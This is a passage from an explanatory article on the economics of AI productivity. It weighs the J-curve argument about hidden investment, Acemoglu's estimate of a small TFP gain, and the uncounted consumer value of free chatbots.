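Between the last two columns, measured productivity rises by 8.4% (103 ÷ 95), while total output rises by 3%. The later error concerns TFP. Output per worker is 3% higher after the reorganisation, but most of the increase is a return on two years of work that nobody recorded as investment.

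### What would count against the J-curve

A J-curve could explain why TFP has been weak while firms invest heavily in AI. But TFP would also be weak if chatbots contributed very little. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need evidence of the hidden investment and of a later return on it.

Uncounted investment in AI would have to be large to lower measured growth much. American executives planned to spend an average of $710 more per employee on AI in 2026 than in 2025. Output per American worker is very roughly $190,000 a year, so the increase equals about 0.4% of output. Even if the national accounts counted none of it as investment, it could reduce measured growth in 2026 by only about 0.4 percentage points. The true reduction would be smaller because the accounts do count hardware and much software as investment.

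Staff time could matter more. If the average employee spent 15 more minutes a week on learning AI or reorganising work than a year earlier, measured productivity growth would be about 0.6 percentage points lower (0.25 hours ÷ 40 hours). Nobody publishes a national figure for this time. If a survey found that employees spent only a minute or two a week on it, that would be strong evidence against a large hidden investment.

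If gains come late, firms that reorganised early should also have started to benefit by now. Nam found no clear productivity gain in Korean firms up to five years after they adopted AI, which is evidence against the argument, although many of those firms adopted older kinds of AI. The American customer support agents are a different kind of counterexample, because they needed only three hours of training and improved quickly, without a long dip. The J-curve therefore better explains missing gains that require a firm to change how people work together, such as shorter meetings, than gains one person can make alone.

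Supporters of the argument also need to say how long the dip should last. Daly recounts that about four decades passed between commercial electric lighting in 1879 and the transformation of factories in the 1920s. Owners first had to redesign factories built around steam power. She compares a bank that uses AI to check loan documents but leaves the rest of its approval process unchanged to a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but left its machines where they were.

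The historical comparisons are also biased. Economists compare AI with electricity and computers because those technologies eventually transformed the economy. These J-curve comparisons leave out technologies that disappointed early and never produced large gains. Daly allows that generative AI may prove useful without being the innovation that leads firms to reorganise.

Executives' forecasts can be tested sooner than the prediction that the 1920s will repeat. In summer 2026, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 0.6% a year over the next three years. If they still report gains of 0.2% a year in 2029, after several more years of spending, supporters of the argument that gains come late will have to explain another delay. National statistics alone are unlikely to settle the question by then, because even a gain of 0.6% a year is small compared with ordinary fluctuations.

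### Acemoglu's case for a small effect

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the total effect will be small even after firms have had time to adjust. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

He starts with the roughly 20% of work tasks, weighted by value, that AI could affect. He then assumes that using AI will be worth the cost within ten years for only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes a 27% saving on each task, the average of the 14% gain in customer support and the 40% saving in the ChatGPT writing experiment. Labour is about half of the cost of production, so total costs fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives 0.66%. He lowers the result to 0.53% because early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while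 many other tasks have no clear measure of success.

The share of tasks now looks too low. By the second quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, people were using generative AI in 6.3% of work hours. His inputs also come from studies of early language models, done before agents could carry out long tasks. And his calculation leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could eventually matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

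The total is harder to reject. If workers save 2.2% of their hours and labour is about half of costs, AI could already have raised TFP by about 1.2%, nearly twice his ten-year limit. But if only a third of the saved time becomes output, the gain is 0.4%, below his limit. The disagreement therefore depends more on what people do with the time AI saves than on how widely they use it.

### Free use at home

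GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, also leaves out most of the benefit people get from free chatbots. It includes a $20 subscription, but not the value of a free answer about a tax form or a child's homework. The omission matters because most ChatGPT messages are not about work.

Economists estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a while. Using this method, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They multiplied an average of $98 a month per user by about 82 million users over the year. The total equals roughly 0.3% of American GDP in 2024.

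The estimate is uncertain because it depends on what people say they would accept, and users may find it hard to separate a chatbot's value at home from its value at work. Some of the benefit comes from uses that reduce measured output. If a tenant uses a chatbot to write a letter she would otherwise have paid a lawyer $200 for, she saves $200, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee.
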